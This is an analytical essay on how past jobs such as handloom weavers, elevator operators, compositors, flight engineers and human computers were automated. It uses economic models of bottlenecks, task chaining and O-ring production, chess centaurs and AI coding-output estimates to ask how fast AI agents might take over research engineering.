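AT&T was an unusual employer, so its telephone operators are a weak guide on their own. Five other roles help show which parts of their story were typical: handloom weavers, elevator operators, newspaper compositors, airline flight engineers, and human "computers", who did calculations by hand. Human computers are the closest of the five to research engineers. Histories of computing also describe "coders", whose whole job compilers supposedly took over in the 1950s, but probably few people ever held that job.

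### Handloom weavers

Spinners twist raw cotton into yarn, and weavers turn the yarn into cloth on a loom. Machines took over spinning first. According to *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024), spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s. By about 1795 it took 300 hours. Yarn became so cheap that demand for weavers rose sharply. Weaving was easy to learn and needed little equipment, so thousands of people took it up at home, including many former spinners. In *Technological Change, Marxist Contradictions and Institutional Revolutions*, Robert Allen (2016) puts the number of weavers in the early nineteenth century at a quarter of a million, about a tenth of the adult male workforce.

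Edmund Cartwright invented a power loom in 1785 and began using it in a Manchester mill. He had expected the problem to be simple, since clockwork dolls could already imitate human movements, but he spent decades and a fortune on it. In Allen's account, power looms were not good enough to compete with handloom weavers until the 1820s. According to an 1823 text in the Modern History Sourcebook, there were about 2,000 steam looms around Manchester in 1818 and 5,732 in 1821, and at least 10,000 in all of Britain by 1823.

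Even 10,000 power looms could do only a small part of the weaving. According to Spartacus Educational's *Handloom Weavers*, a boy with a power loom could weave three and a half pieces of cloth in the time a skilled hand weaver took to weave one. At that rate, the looms of 1823 replaced at most 35,000 hand weavers, or about one in seven.

The weavers' pay had already collapsed by then, and most of the fall came before there were many power looms. Acemoglu and Johnson report that weavers' real wages more than halved between 1806 and 1820, and connect this with the spread of power looms in the 1810s. But *The Industrial Revolution*, an older economic history, says that machinery can't have caused the misery behind a strike of 10,000 weavers in 1813, since the power loom was still at an early stage. The early fall more likely happened because too many people had taken up an easy trade.

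Low pay probably also helped the handloom survive. By 1840 a building labourer in Lancashire earned about three times as much as a handloom weaver. Mill owners who had bought power looms still gave work to hand weavers, according to the local history site Cottontown, and laid them off first when trade was bad. Karl Marx wrote that the weavers' extinction took several decades and was complete in 1838. But an official inquiry published in 1840, which *The Industrial Revolution* quotes, described the number of handlooms cotton weavers were still using as surprising.

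Hand weaving ended because improving power looms lowered the price of cloth, and hand weavers' earnings fell with it until they barely covered subsistence. No single employer decided to end the role, and the weavers had no cutover like those at the telephone exchanges. Their falling income was therefore a much earlier sign of trouble than their falling numbers.

### Elevator operators

An elevator operator drove the car, stopped it level with the floor, worked the doors and decided which passengers to collect next. Engineers automated these tasks one at a time. Stephen Nichols, an elevator engineer quoted in The Health Care Blog, dates push buttons to 1892, electronic signal control to 1924 and automatic doors to 1948. He says the first operatorless elevator was in the Atlantic Refining Building in Dallas, in 1950.

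Elevator World's *The History of Operatorless Elevators* dates the first ones more than fifty years earlier, to push-button machines in private houses and small apartment buildings. The two accounts are compatible if Nichols means large commercial buildings. An elevator in a private house rarely gets more than one call at a time, while one in an office tower serves crowds on many floors every morning. Small buildings therefore had a working substitute for the operator decades before large ones, just as small telephone companies had one before big-city exchanges did.

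Public fear, the usual explanation for the delay in popular accounts, was only part of the cause. Elevator World's *The Same as It Was* gives two reasons why operators stayed: elevators still needed them for essential tasks, and passengers were more comfortable with them. An elevator historian quoted by Gizmodo says people would walk into a driverless car, look around and walk straight out again to find the operator. But this fear lasted well into the period when operators were losing their jobs. A 1963 news story on the website Realtime1960s describes young women in New York who would not board an empty car and waited until about half a dozen people were inside. Some owners of newer buildings responded by installing television cameras rather than bringing back operators.

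Another common explanation is the New York strike of September 1945. Gizmodo introduces it with the words "everything changed" and says it kept 1.5 million office workers from their jobs and cost the city $100 million in lost taxes. On 28 September, the strike's fifth day, the War Labor Board persuaded both sides to accept arbitration, according to the Timaru Herald's *Lift Workers' Strike* (1945).

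The strike gave building owners a strong reason to want elevators that needed no operator, but automatic doors came three years later and the Dallas installation five years later. GOBankingRates' *6 Jobs From the 1950s That Are Practically Obsolete Today* says that most new elevators weren't automatic in 1950 but nearly all were by 1959. The claim is plausible, but this is a personal finance site and it gives no figures. A 1953 patent application, quoted in Elevator World's *1950s Innovations in Elevator Cab Design*, does describe automatic elevators as "rapidly increasing in popularity". The strike may have sped up the change, but the timing fits the arrival of better machines at least as well.

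Elevator operators disappeared quickly once large buildings had a suitable machine to replace them. The president of their union said in 1963 that New York had 10,000 operators, down from 35,000 in 1950, a fall of 71 percent in thirteen years. At the same yearly rate, the fall would have reached 90 percent in about 1974, which is close to the union president's own forecast that the job would be gone from the city within a decade. These figures are a union leader's round numbers for one city. Thousands of operators were still at work four years after nearly all new elevators had become automatic, presumably because owners of old buildings were slow to replace equipment that still ran.

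### Newspaper compositors

Compositors set a newspaper's words in type. In New York they used the Linotype, a keyboard machine that cast each line in hot metal. From the 1960s publishers wanted to replace it with computers and photocomposition, which puts text on photographic paper or film. The New York Times first aimed to switch in 1964, according to *Bogus! When Typesetters Were Paid To Set Copy That Was Thrown Away*.

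The main obstacle was the local printers' union, Typographical Union No. 6, known as "Big Six". It had recently been through a 114-day newspaper strike, and in 1965 the publishers gave up their right to introduce new forms of automation in bargaining with it. The New York Post spent weeks trying to install a typesetting computer. The union's leader, Bertram Powers, demanded half of the savings in wages, and the publisher gave up the machine, according to Time's *Newsmen v. Printers*. Newspapers in other cities adopted early electronic typesetting, some after negotiating with their unions and others after breaking them.

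In September 1973 Powers disguised himself as an apprentice and slipped into a trade show to look at the latest photocomposing equipment, according to History of Information. A salesman told him the equipment was good enough to make union printers irrelevant. The following May a dispute stopped the printers' work at the Daily News. History of Information calls it a strike, while NYU Special Collections' *New York Daily News Printers Locked Out* describes photographs from 7 May 1974 as showing a lockout. Either way, the paper found it could print two million copies a day without its printers.

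The newspapers and the printers' union reached an agreement on 29 July 1974. The newspapers could automate, and in return 1,785 printers received job security, 810 of them at the Times, according to History of Information's *The New York Times and NY Daily News Introduce Typesetting Automation*. Time's *New York Goes Modern* reported that union members approved the eleven-year contract by 1,009 votes to 41. The Times still took four years to finish the change. It set its last issue by Linotype on 2 July 1978 and switched to photocomposition the next day.

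The contract legally permitted automation, but the union probably agreed to it because of the stoppage at the Daily News. The printers could stop a newspaper from coming out in 1965 but no longer could by 1974, though they still had enough power to get good terms. At the Times, Linotype work ended overnight, while the guaranteed jobs could last until the printers retired, so someone who counted only the printers on the payroll in 1979 could easily have concluded that the new machines had changed little.

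### Flight engineers

Many large airliners used to carry a flight engineer, who sat behind the two pilots and looked after the engines, fuel and other systems. The job began with repairs. Pan American gave its flying boats a flight engineer in 1935, when aircraft often landed at places with no mechanics (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981, *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement*).

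By 1947, airline representatives were telling regulators that domestic flights no longer needed any of the flight engineers' old duties, such as repairing aircraft at isolated stations, controlling engine power or monitoring fuel. The unions answered that heavier air traffic, more complex aircraft and constant radio work were tiring the pilots. After a series of accidents, regulators sided with the unions in 1948 and required a flight engineer on any transport aircraft certified to take off at more than 80,000 pounds. The first American jetliners therefore carried three people in the cockpit, although the military and foreign-airline versions had no third position.

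In 1965 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) replaced the weight rule with crew sizes based on workload, and certified the DC-9 jet for two pilots. It did the same for the Boeing 737 in 1967. But unions could still insist on a third crew member, so for several years the size of a 737 crew varied by airline. A federal arbitration panel gave United Airlines' pilots a third crew member on the 737 in 1970, and United kept the position until 1981, according to Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner*. Frontier's pilots gave it up in 1976. Wien's pilots went on strike over it in 1977 and accepted two-person crews two years later.

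The pilots' union also objected when the FAA certified a larger DC-9 for two pilots in August 1980. The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)* reported that the union reached an agreement with the government that averted a walkout. President Reagan appointed a task force of three experts, which concluded unanimously on 2 July 1981 that two people could fly the aircraft safely and that a third would not make it safer. The task force expected the same to be true of the upcoming Boeing 757 and 767 and the Airbus A310.

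The task force was advising on a decision the FAA had already made, though people often describe its advice as the ruling that ended the flight engineer's job. Jets with two-person crews already accounted for 42 percent of scheduled passenger departures in 1980. The task force's main effect was to weaken the safety argument for a third crew member on new aircraft. That mattered a good deal because Eastern Air Lines, the first customer for the 757, had agreed under union pressure to keep the position.

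The last duty left to the third crew member was hard to automate because it was so vague. *Aviation's Safeguard*, by the pilots' union ALPA, describes an extra set of eyes, ears and hands in case a pilot fell ill or the workload suddenly rose. Nobody could build and test a machine for that, so airlines could only fly without the third person and see whether more aircraft crashed. McLucas and colleagues examined the rival studies of accidents and found the record of two-person crews at least as good. They also noticed that pilots used to three-person crews tended to doubt that two were as safe, while those used to two saw no difference.

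The decision applied to new designs, so airlines still needed flight engineers on older jets with three-person cockpits. The role's decline depended partly on how long airlines kept those aircraft.

### Human computers

Langley, a laboratory of the US aeronautics agency NACA, set up its first pool of human computers in 1935, with five women who took over calculations that engineers had been doing themselves. *When the Computer Wore a Skirt* (McLennan and Gainer, 2012) reports that Langley had 75 human computers in 1942 and had trained about 400 by 1946. Most of their work consisted of reading measurements from photographic film of wind-tunnel tests, running the calculations, and plotting the results on graph paper. They used slide rules and desk calculators that could multiply and find square roots, so machines were already doing some of the arithmetic.

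NACA acquired an electronic computer for Langley in 1947, but human computers continued to work there into the 1970s. A group of them took charge of writing the machine's programs, which ran from punched tape. NASA, which succeeded NACA in 1958, was still hiring human computers at Langley in 1967, when Christine Darden joined.

The change is easier to follow at a smaller NACA site in the California desert, later called Dryden. Sheryll Powers, an engineer who worked there for decades, describes it in *A Biased Historical Perspective of Women in the Engineering Field at Dryden*. Instruments on a test aircraft drew lines on a roll of film. To turn a line into a number, a human computer measured its distance from a reference line, looked up the value on a calibration chart and then did the calculation. Electronic computers began to take over the calculations in the 1960s, but people still had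 to read the film. Soon afterwards the engineers replaced the film with magnetic tape recorders, so nobody had to read the data by hand.

Ending the role at Dryden took a new kind of recorder as well as the electronic computer. Reading film had been a bottleneck, and engineers removed it by changing how the aircraft recorded its data, so they never had to build a machine that could read film as well as a person.

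Three of the women who had worked as computers at Dryden became engineers, including one with no degree, and two of the three found the move fairly easy. Another, who had a mathematics degree, became head of the programming and data processing branch. The others were left running programs that other people had written, and eventually quit, retired or moved to other jobs. At first, the new programming jobs required a degree, which most of the computers Dryden had hired locally did not have.

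Dorothy Vaughan, who had managed the segregated group of Black women computers at Langley, later became an expert FORTRAN programmer, according to the Computer History Museum's *Hidden Figures No Longer*. Careers like hers are well known partly because they were exceptional. During the Second World War, nearly 200 women worked as computers on the ballistics project that produced the electronic machine ENIAC. *When Computers Were Women* reports that the project chose six of them to program it. Others may have become programmers later, but ENIAC at first needed far fewer programmers than there had been human computers.

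Sources disagree about when the role ended. NASA says that electronic computers gradually replaced the women at Dryden in the 15 years after 1949. *Before Computers Were Machines, They Were Women* (Smithsonian Magazine, 2026) says that teams of human computers remained common until the 1980s, when the supply of electronic computers caught up with demand. The article covers far more than one laboratory, but a date twenty years later than Dryden's needs a headcount to support it, and the article gives none. Its explanation would still help explain what happened at Langley. Aircraft and spacecraft tests produced more and more data, so there could have been work for both the machines and the women for quite a while.

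### Coders

When the mathematicians Herman Goldstine and John von Neumann planned how people would use electronic computers, they borrowed from the way the US Army organised human computers. At the Army's ballistics laboratory, a mathematician worked out the method, and the human computers followed step-by-step instructions on a printed sheet. In the new scheme, one person would draw a flow diagram of the program, and translating each box into machine instructions would then be routine. Many histories assume that a low-status worker called a coder did this translation.

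*The Myth of the Coder* makes a strong case that there were hardly any coders whose whole job was to translate flow diagrams into machine instructions. If that role had been common, compilers, which translate a more readable language into instructions a machine can run, would have automated all of it and been an ideal precedent for AI that writes software. The computer maker UNIVAC planned separate jobs for programmers and coders in 1949. By the time its first machine was ready in 1951, it had dropped the idea, and one of its staff told a potential customer that the company did not distinguish between them. At a conference at MIT in 1954, only 8 of more than 50 participants said that their organisations made the distinction, and only Douglas Aircraft applied it strictly. The 13 data-processing occupations that the Department of Labor listed in 1959 included a "coding clerk", who prepared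 data, but no job turning flow diagrams into instructions.

The idea owed much of its popularity to Grace Hopper, who ran UNIVAC's automatic programming department. Three articles by Hopper and her team in 1955 contain about 60 percent of the mentions of coders that *The Myth of the Coder* found in computing trade magazines between 1954 and 1960. Hopper was promoting early compilers, and it helped her case to describe a worker whom compilers could replace. She admitted that the distinction between programmer and coder "has never been clearly made".

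Compilers therefore automated a task that programmers had been doing themselves. Haldar's *When Compilers Were the AI That Scared Programmers* reports that Hopper's colleagues and managers worried that automatic programming would make them obsolete, but that the easier languages instead let in newcomers who had never learned to write machine instructions.

The coders' case supports the view that AI will change research engineering without ending it, because research engineers also both plan work and carry it out. But the match isn't close, because a compiler could only translate a program that a person had already worked out in detail. An AI agent can start from a vague request and decide on some of the steps, so it may take over part of the planning as well. Human computers are the better precedent for the loss of a whole role, and coders for the loss of one task within a role.

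### How long each transition took

The table uses the dates from the first section. "Wide use" is the date when automation reached roughly half of the relevant equipment or traffic or, where no such figure exists, the date when the named site changed over. Empty cells mean there is no reliable figure. The table omits coders because few employers had that role to lose.

| Role | Working substitute | First serious adoption | Peak employment | 90 percent fall | Adoption lag | Decline period |
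|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone operators (US) | 1890s in small exchanges, about 1917 in big cities | 1919 (Bell) | About 1950 | About 1984 (88 percent) | About 20 years from 1917 | About 35 years |
| Handloom weavers (Britain) | By 1818 | By 1818 | Early 1800s | | | |
| Elevator operators (US) | 1890s in small buildings, about 1950 in large ones | 1950s in large buildings | | | Under 10 years from 1950 (new elevators) | |
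| Compositors (New York) | 1960s | 1974–78 | | | About 14 years (New York Times, from its first plan) | |
| Flight engineers (US jets) | 1965 | Mid-1960s | | | More than 15 years | |
| Human computers (NACA and NASA) | By 1947 | 1947 | | | 15 to 20 years (Dryden) | |

The last column is almost empty because only the telephone operators have a headcount near both the peak and the end. The New York elevator figures suggest a decline lasting roughly 24 years, but only if 1950 was the peak and the early pace continued. There is therefore very little data to support confident statements about how many years a job takes to disappear.

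The adoption lags look more consistent, at about 10 to 20 years, but much of that consistency comes from the choice of starting date. Counting from the push-button machines of the 1890s increases the lag for elevators from under 10 years to about 60. An earlier start roughly doubles the lag for telephones, to about 40 years. The lag depends more on the starting date than on the role. The later date is usually better for forecasting, because it marks when the machine could do the work the employer needed, but it is easier to identify in hindsight. In 1930, the owner of an office tower could reasonably have thought either that automatic elevators already existed or that they were still many years away.

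### What set off the final stage

The final stage had a different trigger in each role:

- **Cost.** Power looms made cloth so cheap that hand weavers could no longer earn a living from it.
- **A missing piece of technology.** Large buildings needed automatic doors and better controls before they could do without elevator operators, and Dryden needed magnetic tape as well as electronic computers.
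- **A contract.** New York's printers let the newspapers automate in return for job security, after a stoppage had shown that the Daily News could print without them.
- **Official approval.** The FAA allowed jets with two-person crews in 1965, and the 1981 task force undermined the case for keeping a third person on new ones.

The list does not include public trust or strikes as separate causes. Passengers' fear may have kept some elevator operators employed longer, but the job still disappeared once automatic elevators were good enough. The 1945 strike came too early to have started the change in large buildings by itself.

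Compositors and flight engineers differ from the other roles because their unions had the power to refuse a machine that already worked. The years of delay at the New York Times and on United's 737s mostly reflect the unions' bargaining strength, so they are poor evidence about how long a transition takes when nobody can block it. The delays for elevators in large buildings and for the early power loom came mainly from the machines' limitations, and would probably have happened even if every worker had welcomed the machines.

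Six roles are also too few to set firm limits on the next one. If research engineering were a random draw from the same population as the five roles with an adoption lag in the table, its lag would be equally likely to rank anywhere from first to sixth. It would therefore have a one in six chance of a shorter lag than elevators, the shortest in the table, and the same chance of a longer lag than all five. The real uncertainty is larger, because historians picked these roles for having ended, and the lags are based on rough dates from particular cities, companies and laboratories.

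## Why can a role lose tasks slowly and then end suddenly?

Part of the answer is arithmetic. If machines speed up a share f of a job by a factor of s, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job speeds up by

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. With f = 0.9 and s = 10, the job goes 5.3 times as fast. With s = 100, it goes 9.2 times as fast. Even infinitely fast machines can't raise output per person more than tenfold, because people still do a tenth of the work at the old speed. A task that people still do and that limits the whole process in this way is called a bottleneck task.

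Automating the later tasks in a job is worth much more than automating the early ones. Automating the first half can at most double output per person. Going from 90 to 95 percent also doubles the limit, from ten times the original output to twenty, and automating the last 5 percent removes the limit.

These gains also depend on people moving to the work that is left. If ten workers each do one of ten equally long tasks and machines take over nine of them, the firm can make ten times as much, provided the nine displaced workers can learn the tenth task. Otherwise, it makes the same amount as before with one worker. In *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation might affect the whole economy, bottlenecks likewise weaken as people move to the tasks that machines can't yet do. The model lets everyone move immediately, so it probably understates bottlenecks among specialists.

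### Why employment can rise until near the end

Whether partial automation creates or destroys jobs depends on how much more people buy when the product gets cheaper. The essay *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* gives the example of a firm whose ten workers each make one calculator a day. If automation lets each worker make ten, and customers want no more calculators than before, the firm will dismiss nine workers. If the lower price attracts enough new customers, the firm will hire more workers.

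A short formula combines this with the bottleneck. Let c be the cost of having a machine do some work, relative to the wage for the same work. A product that used to cost 1 in wages now costs (1 − f) + fc. Suppose the firm sets its price equal to its cost, and demand has an elasticity of e, meaning that a 1 percent price cut raises sales by about e percent. Sales are then ((1 − f) + fc)^(−e) times their old level, and each unit sold needs only 1 − f as much human work. Employment relative to the start is therefore

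(1 − f) × ((1 − f) + fc)^(−e)

The table gives the results for machines that cost a twentieth of the wage (c = 0.05).

| Share of the work automated | Employment if e = 1.5 | Employment if e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 1.31 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 1.81 | 0.26 |
| 99% | 0.69 | 0.04 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

When demand responds strongly to price, automation increases employment at first, because cheaper products bring in new customers faster than the machines save labour. Employment grows until machines do about 89 percent of the work, and it stays above its starting level until they do more than 98 percent. Once machines do all the work, extra demand creates no jobs. If machines took over two percentage points of the original work every year, employment would rise for almost 45 years and then fall to zero in a little over five.

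Headcount is a poor guide to how much of a role has been automated. In the same example, employment is 1.31 times its starting level both when machines do half the work and when they do about 97 percent of it. Telephone operators followed roughly this pattern, since their numbers seem to have peaked when well over half of Bell's telephones already had dials.

The formula assumes that wages, machine costs and quality stay the same, that firms pass on all their savings, and that e never changes. The last assumption is the least realistic. At 99 percent automation with e = 1.5, customers would have to buy about 69 times as much as at the start. In most markets they would have had enough long before that, so employment would start to fall earlier and the end would look less sudden.

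The final tasks may also be slower to automate than the others. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which machines improve by learning from the data that work produces. Automation can be fast at first, but the share of tasks that people do eventually shrinks according to a power law. For example, the share might halve each time the elapsed time doubles, from 10 percent after ten years to 5 percent after twenty and 2.5 percent after forty. This leaves a "fat tail" of tasks that machines could do but people still do more cheaply.

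That result assumes a whole economy with a fixed amount of capital. If the economy can keep building more machines, Farboodi and colleagues find explosive growth instead. They also find that a group of closely related tasks can automate quickly while the rest of the economy lags behind, because data from one task improves the machines that do the others in the group. So one role could end quickly even if human work in general ends slowly. The role would end suddenly if its last few tasks were automated at about the same time, which could happen for several reasons.

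### Reliability over many steps

One reason is that small errors compound over a long job. An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will complete 100 steps without a mistake only about 37 percent of the time (0.99^100). At 99.9 percent per step, it will succeed about 90 percent of the time.

An employer would need someone to watch the first agent. If a person checked its work every ten steps, it would have a 90 percent chance of reaching each check without a mistake. The second agent has the same chance of finishing the whole job without a mistake. The supervisor could therefore check once per job instead of ten times, and the employer might drop that check too if a failed job is easy to spot and cheap to repeat.

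The improvement is less than one percentage point, but it means making a tenth as many mistakes, which may be hard. Some employers could not accept even one failure in ten jobs. An agent would need to get 99.99 percent of steps right to complete 99 percent of these jobs.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that any one of them ruins the job. In practice, an agent may notice that a program has crashed and fix it. If the first agent repaired half its mistakes, it would finish 61 percent of the jobs instead of 37 percent, the same improvement as if it had made half as many mistakes.

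*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) studies how the need for checking affects what a firm automates. Its example is a data scientist who finds data, builds an analysis and drafts a report. If AI does all three steps, the data scientist can check only the report, which takes the same effort whether AI did one of the steps or all of them. Adding a step to this "chain" makes a wrong result more likely, but it saves a person from doing the step or checking it separately. A firm may therefore give AI a step that a person would do better.

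An invented example shows how abrupt the change can be. Suppose a job has five steps, each of which takes a person an hour. Checking the result of any chain of steps takes two hours, and if the result is wrong, the AI redoes the chain at no cost and the person checks it again. If the AI gets each step right 80 percent of the time, it gets all five right in about one attempt in three, so the person would spend an average of 6.1 hours checking, compared with five hours to do the job by hand. Shorter chains don't save time either, so the firm uses no AI. At 85 percent, the average for the full chain falls to 4.5 hours, and the firm's best choice is to give the AI all five steps. The switch from no steps to all five happens at about 83 percent.

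At the switch, the worker goes from doing every step to doing none, but their hours barely change. Further improvement mostly reduces the time spent on repeated checks, which falls towards two hours. In this model a person always checks the end of the chain, so the role remains as a checking job until the firm finds a way to do without the check.

Demirer and colleagues looked for signs of chaining by comparing records of how people use Anthropic's models with descriptions of business processes, which list the steps in order, and with the tasks of American occupations, which they had a language model put in order. The steps AI performed were next to each other far more often than they would be by chance. AI was also more likely to perform a given step in workflows where it performed the neighbouring ones. This supports the idea that firms automate in blocks, but the data cover one period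 and don't show any firm switching suddenly as the models improved.

### The value of the last human task

People may also become better at the tasks they keep. In the economist Michael Kremer's O-ring theory of production, a product needs many steps, and doing one badly ruins the value of the others. The theory is named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies the theory to a worker who divides a fixed amount of time between tasks, and whose output is the quality of all the tasks multiplied together.

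Suppose a worker spends a quarter of the day on each of four tasks and does each at a quality of 1. Output is the product of the four qualities, so it is 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. Machines then take over two of the tasks at the same quality. The worker now has twice as long for each of the other two, and if quality rises in proportion to time, output becomes 1 × 1 × 2 × 2 = 4. If the machines were only half as good as the worker, output would be 0.5 × 0.5 × 2 × 2 = 1, the same as before.

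If a machine takes over the third task as well, the worker spends the whole day on the fourth and does it at a quality of 4. Replacing the worker with another machine of quality 1 would then cut output from 4 to 1. To avoid a loss, the last machine would have to be four times as good at the task as the worker was at the start.

This is a good reason to expect people to keep their jobs longer than a count of automated tasks suggests. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that when tasks depend on each other in this way, the usual indices of exposure to AI overstate how many workers will lose their jobs, and that partial automation can increase workers' income. But the example assumes that quality rises in proportion to time. A lawyer who gets four times as long to think about a case will probably not produce a strategy four times as good. Once extra time stops helping, the machine has to meet a much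 lower standard, and a firm may accept slightly worse work if it no longer has to pay a wage.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May 2026 that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, "everyone does the 10 percent of the job". Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, replies that this is only one possibility. There might instead be less work for lawyers, and firms might need fewer of them. Gans also points out that pay becomes harder to predict once full automation is credible, because the worker's contribution may be more valuable than ever just as the employer gains an alternative to it.

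In the same model, automating one task changes the return from automating the others, as it did at AT&T, so a firm may adopt several machines at once even if the technology has improved smoothly. *Workflows and Automation*, a Stanford working paper, reaches a similar result for a different reason. Doing one task can make a worker better at related ones. An engineer who writes code, for example, may be better at judging experiments. Workers may therefore keep doing some tasks that a machine could do, and the first machines add little to output. Automating the remaining related tasks adds much more, because nobody then needs the practice.

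The essay with the calculator example adds that employers gain most from automating the last task. A firm that spends $10 million to automate one task out of twenty still needs a worker for the other nineteen, but if that task is the only one left, the firm can save the whole wage. A reader replied that such jobs should end with "extreme abruptness", because firms would wait until others had built machines for nineteen of the tasks and then invest in the twentieth.

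This argument works best for an employer with a single worker in the role. A firm with a thousand workers can save the wages of fifty by automating 5% of the work, provided that the others can divide up what remains. Such a firm has a reason to automate the early tasks too, so its workforce could shrink gradually.

### Chess teams

Chess has a precisely scored record of people working with machines that could already beat them. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. The next year Kasparov played a match in León, Spain, in which both players could consult a computer. Between 2005 and 2008, "freestyle" tournaments let people use any software they liked. Players call a team of a person and a computer a centaur.

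In centaur chess, the human partner could help without calculating better than the program. The economist Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *What are humans still good for?* (2013), writes that a person could steer the program towards more promising moves, manage its time, prepare an opening trap, or notice where two programs disagreed and have them look more closely. *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) compared the same players across different kinds of tournament and found that their ability in centaur chess was unrelated, or even negatively related, to their traditional ability.

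The size of the teams' advantage is harder to establish. Kenneth Regan's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* used a 2013 program, Stockfish 4, to evaluate 850 freestyle performances from 2005 to 2008 and about as many by computers from the same years. Teams gave 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched Stockfish's choice of move. But when Regan ranked the performances by the size of their errors, the teams did slightly worse than the computers. Both measures depend on one program's evaluations, and that program spent less time on each move than the players had.

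By November 2013, some players thought that people could no longer improve on a chess program's play in games with ninety minutes per player, though they still could in correspondence chess, where a move can take a day or more. In games lasting a minute or less, people had been no help for some time. Cowen expected the same to happen in ordinary jobs. Someone might help a program read medical scans for thirteen years, finding it harder each year to improve on the program's work, and then suddenly be unable to improve on it at all.

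A tournament a few months later suggests that those players were slightly early. In *The Freestyle Battle 2014*, Nickel (2014) reports that after 18 of the 29 rounds, centaurs led programs playing alone by 53.5 points to 42.5, with 24 wins, 59 draws and 13 losses. Each side had 90 minutes plus 15 seconds per move. Twenty of the centaurs' wins came with the white pieces, which they also had slightly more often, so Nickel concluded that their advantage came mainly from the opening. The 11-win gap could also be partly luck. One private program on powerful hardware had already drawn level with the centaurs, with four wins, four losses and 22 draws.

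In a similar tournament in 2017, a program finished first and the best centaur came third. People therefore remained useful partners for at least 17 years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, but probably not for much longer at that speed of play.

Correspondence players kept their influence for longer. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) describes winning games as late as 2017 by finding moves that the programs of the time had missed. Programs based on neural networks then made winning much harder. Edwards won the 32nd world championship with two more wins than losses, compared with twelve for the winner of the fifth. One of Edwards's wins came from an opponent's clerical error. By November 2025, about 98 percent of games in many correspondence tournaments were draws, according to Nickel (2025), in *Not all draws are the same*.

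Draws alone don't prove that people contribute nothing, because two people who helped their programs equally well would also draw. But if some people still helped much more than others, they ought to win more than one game in fifty.

In chess, the human contribution shrank over many years and disappeared first in games with the least time to think. Time could matter for AI agents too, since a person who takes an hour to review ten minutes of an agent's work has to improve it a great deal to be worth the wait. The comparison has limits, because chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, while part of a research engineer's job is deciding what would count as a good result.

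### What eight times as much code implies

Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day into its software as they did in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, worked out what this might imply about the speed of research, assuming that researchers used to spend half their time on code and that agents gave them no help with the other half.

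With f = 0.5, the bottleneck formula implies that research output can at most double, however fast coding becomes. If research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, useful code could not have more than doubled either, because researchers would have had no use for the rest. An eightfold rise in code means either that extra code can partly replace other work (for instance, researchers can run more experiments instead of thinking longer about which one to run) or that much of the new code has little value.

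Kwa's main estimate is based on the first view. In a standard economic model where the two kinds of work count equally and can partly replace each other, output grows with the square root of code. With 8 times as much code, a researcher would therefore get as much done as if they worked about 2.8 times as fast at everything. The estimate stays within 3 percent of this figure if code is a somewhat better or worse substitute for other work. If code is a much worse substitute, the model implausibly requires that agents make coding at least 23 times as fast and that researchers now spend less than 17 percent of their time on it.

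Others at METR disagree with the conclusion, mostly because lines of code are a poor measure of useful work. In a METR trial in early 2025, ten open-source developers wrote 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Dividing the eightfold rise by a middle value of 1.8 lowers the estimated increase in research output from 2.8 times to about 2.1 times. Kwa's colleague Nate Rush suggested that the code might be 1.5 times as long and that about half of it might have very little value. Under those assumptions, useful code would have risen only about 2.5 times and research output 1.6 times.

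The model also assumes that researchers spend their time in the best way, but they may misjudge how to do so. The developers in the METR trial thought that AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them about 20 percent slower. One developer who replied to Kwa described a strict bottleneck. Agents let the team test far more product ideas, but it found good ones about as often as before. But agents probably help with some work besides coding, which would make Kwa's figure too low. After weighing the objections, Kwa settled on a central estimate of about 2.5 and thought the true figure was probably above 2.

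In April 2026 Anthropic said that AI had fallen "well short of" doubling the overall pace of its progress. Both statements could be true, because research also needs computing power, which faster coding agents don't supply. Under one rule of thumb that Kwa cites, making researchers 2.8 times as fast speeds up research as a whole by only about 1.8 times, and doubling the overall pace would require making them 3.5 times as fast.

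None of these figures shows how close research engineers are to being replaced. An estimate of 2.8 fits equally well whether agents become able to do the other half of the job next year or never do.

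## How much of research engineering do AI agents do now?

At the leading labs, AI agents write much of the code and monitor training runs, while people direct the agents and check their work. The agents are far less dependable at work that needs judgement, such as designing a useful test of an AI system. The best evidence from inside the labs comes from OpenAI, which has published figures on how its researchers use agents, and from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. METR has also tested models on work that is harder to check.

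### Epoch AI's task list

Epoch AI's June 2026 list of more than sixty tasks divides the research cycle into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing ideas and specifications, building code and datasets, running training and evaluations, analysing results, and communicating them. It divides each phase further, so that running, for example, includes monitoring training runs, maintaining chip clusters and keeping finished models available to users. Epoch AI split a task whenever AI might plausibly take over its parts at very different times. It tried to be especially precise about tasks that need research taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a training recipe, because people seem to disagree about them.

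Epoch AI also rated how far current AI automates each task, on this scale:

| Rating | What AI contributes |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | Occasional help, such as looking things up or polishing a write-up |
| 2 | Speeds up parts of the task, while a person does most of it and reviews everything |
| 3 | Does large parts under close direction |
| 4 | Does most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises and approves |
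| 5 | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

A role isn't fully automated until every task the lab still needs is rated 5. An average rating may not show how far away that is. Sixty tasks rated 4 have the same average as 48 tasks rated 5 and 12 rated 0. But in the first case people supervise every task, while in the second they do a fifth of the tasks with no help from AI.

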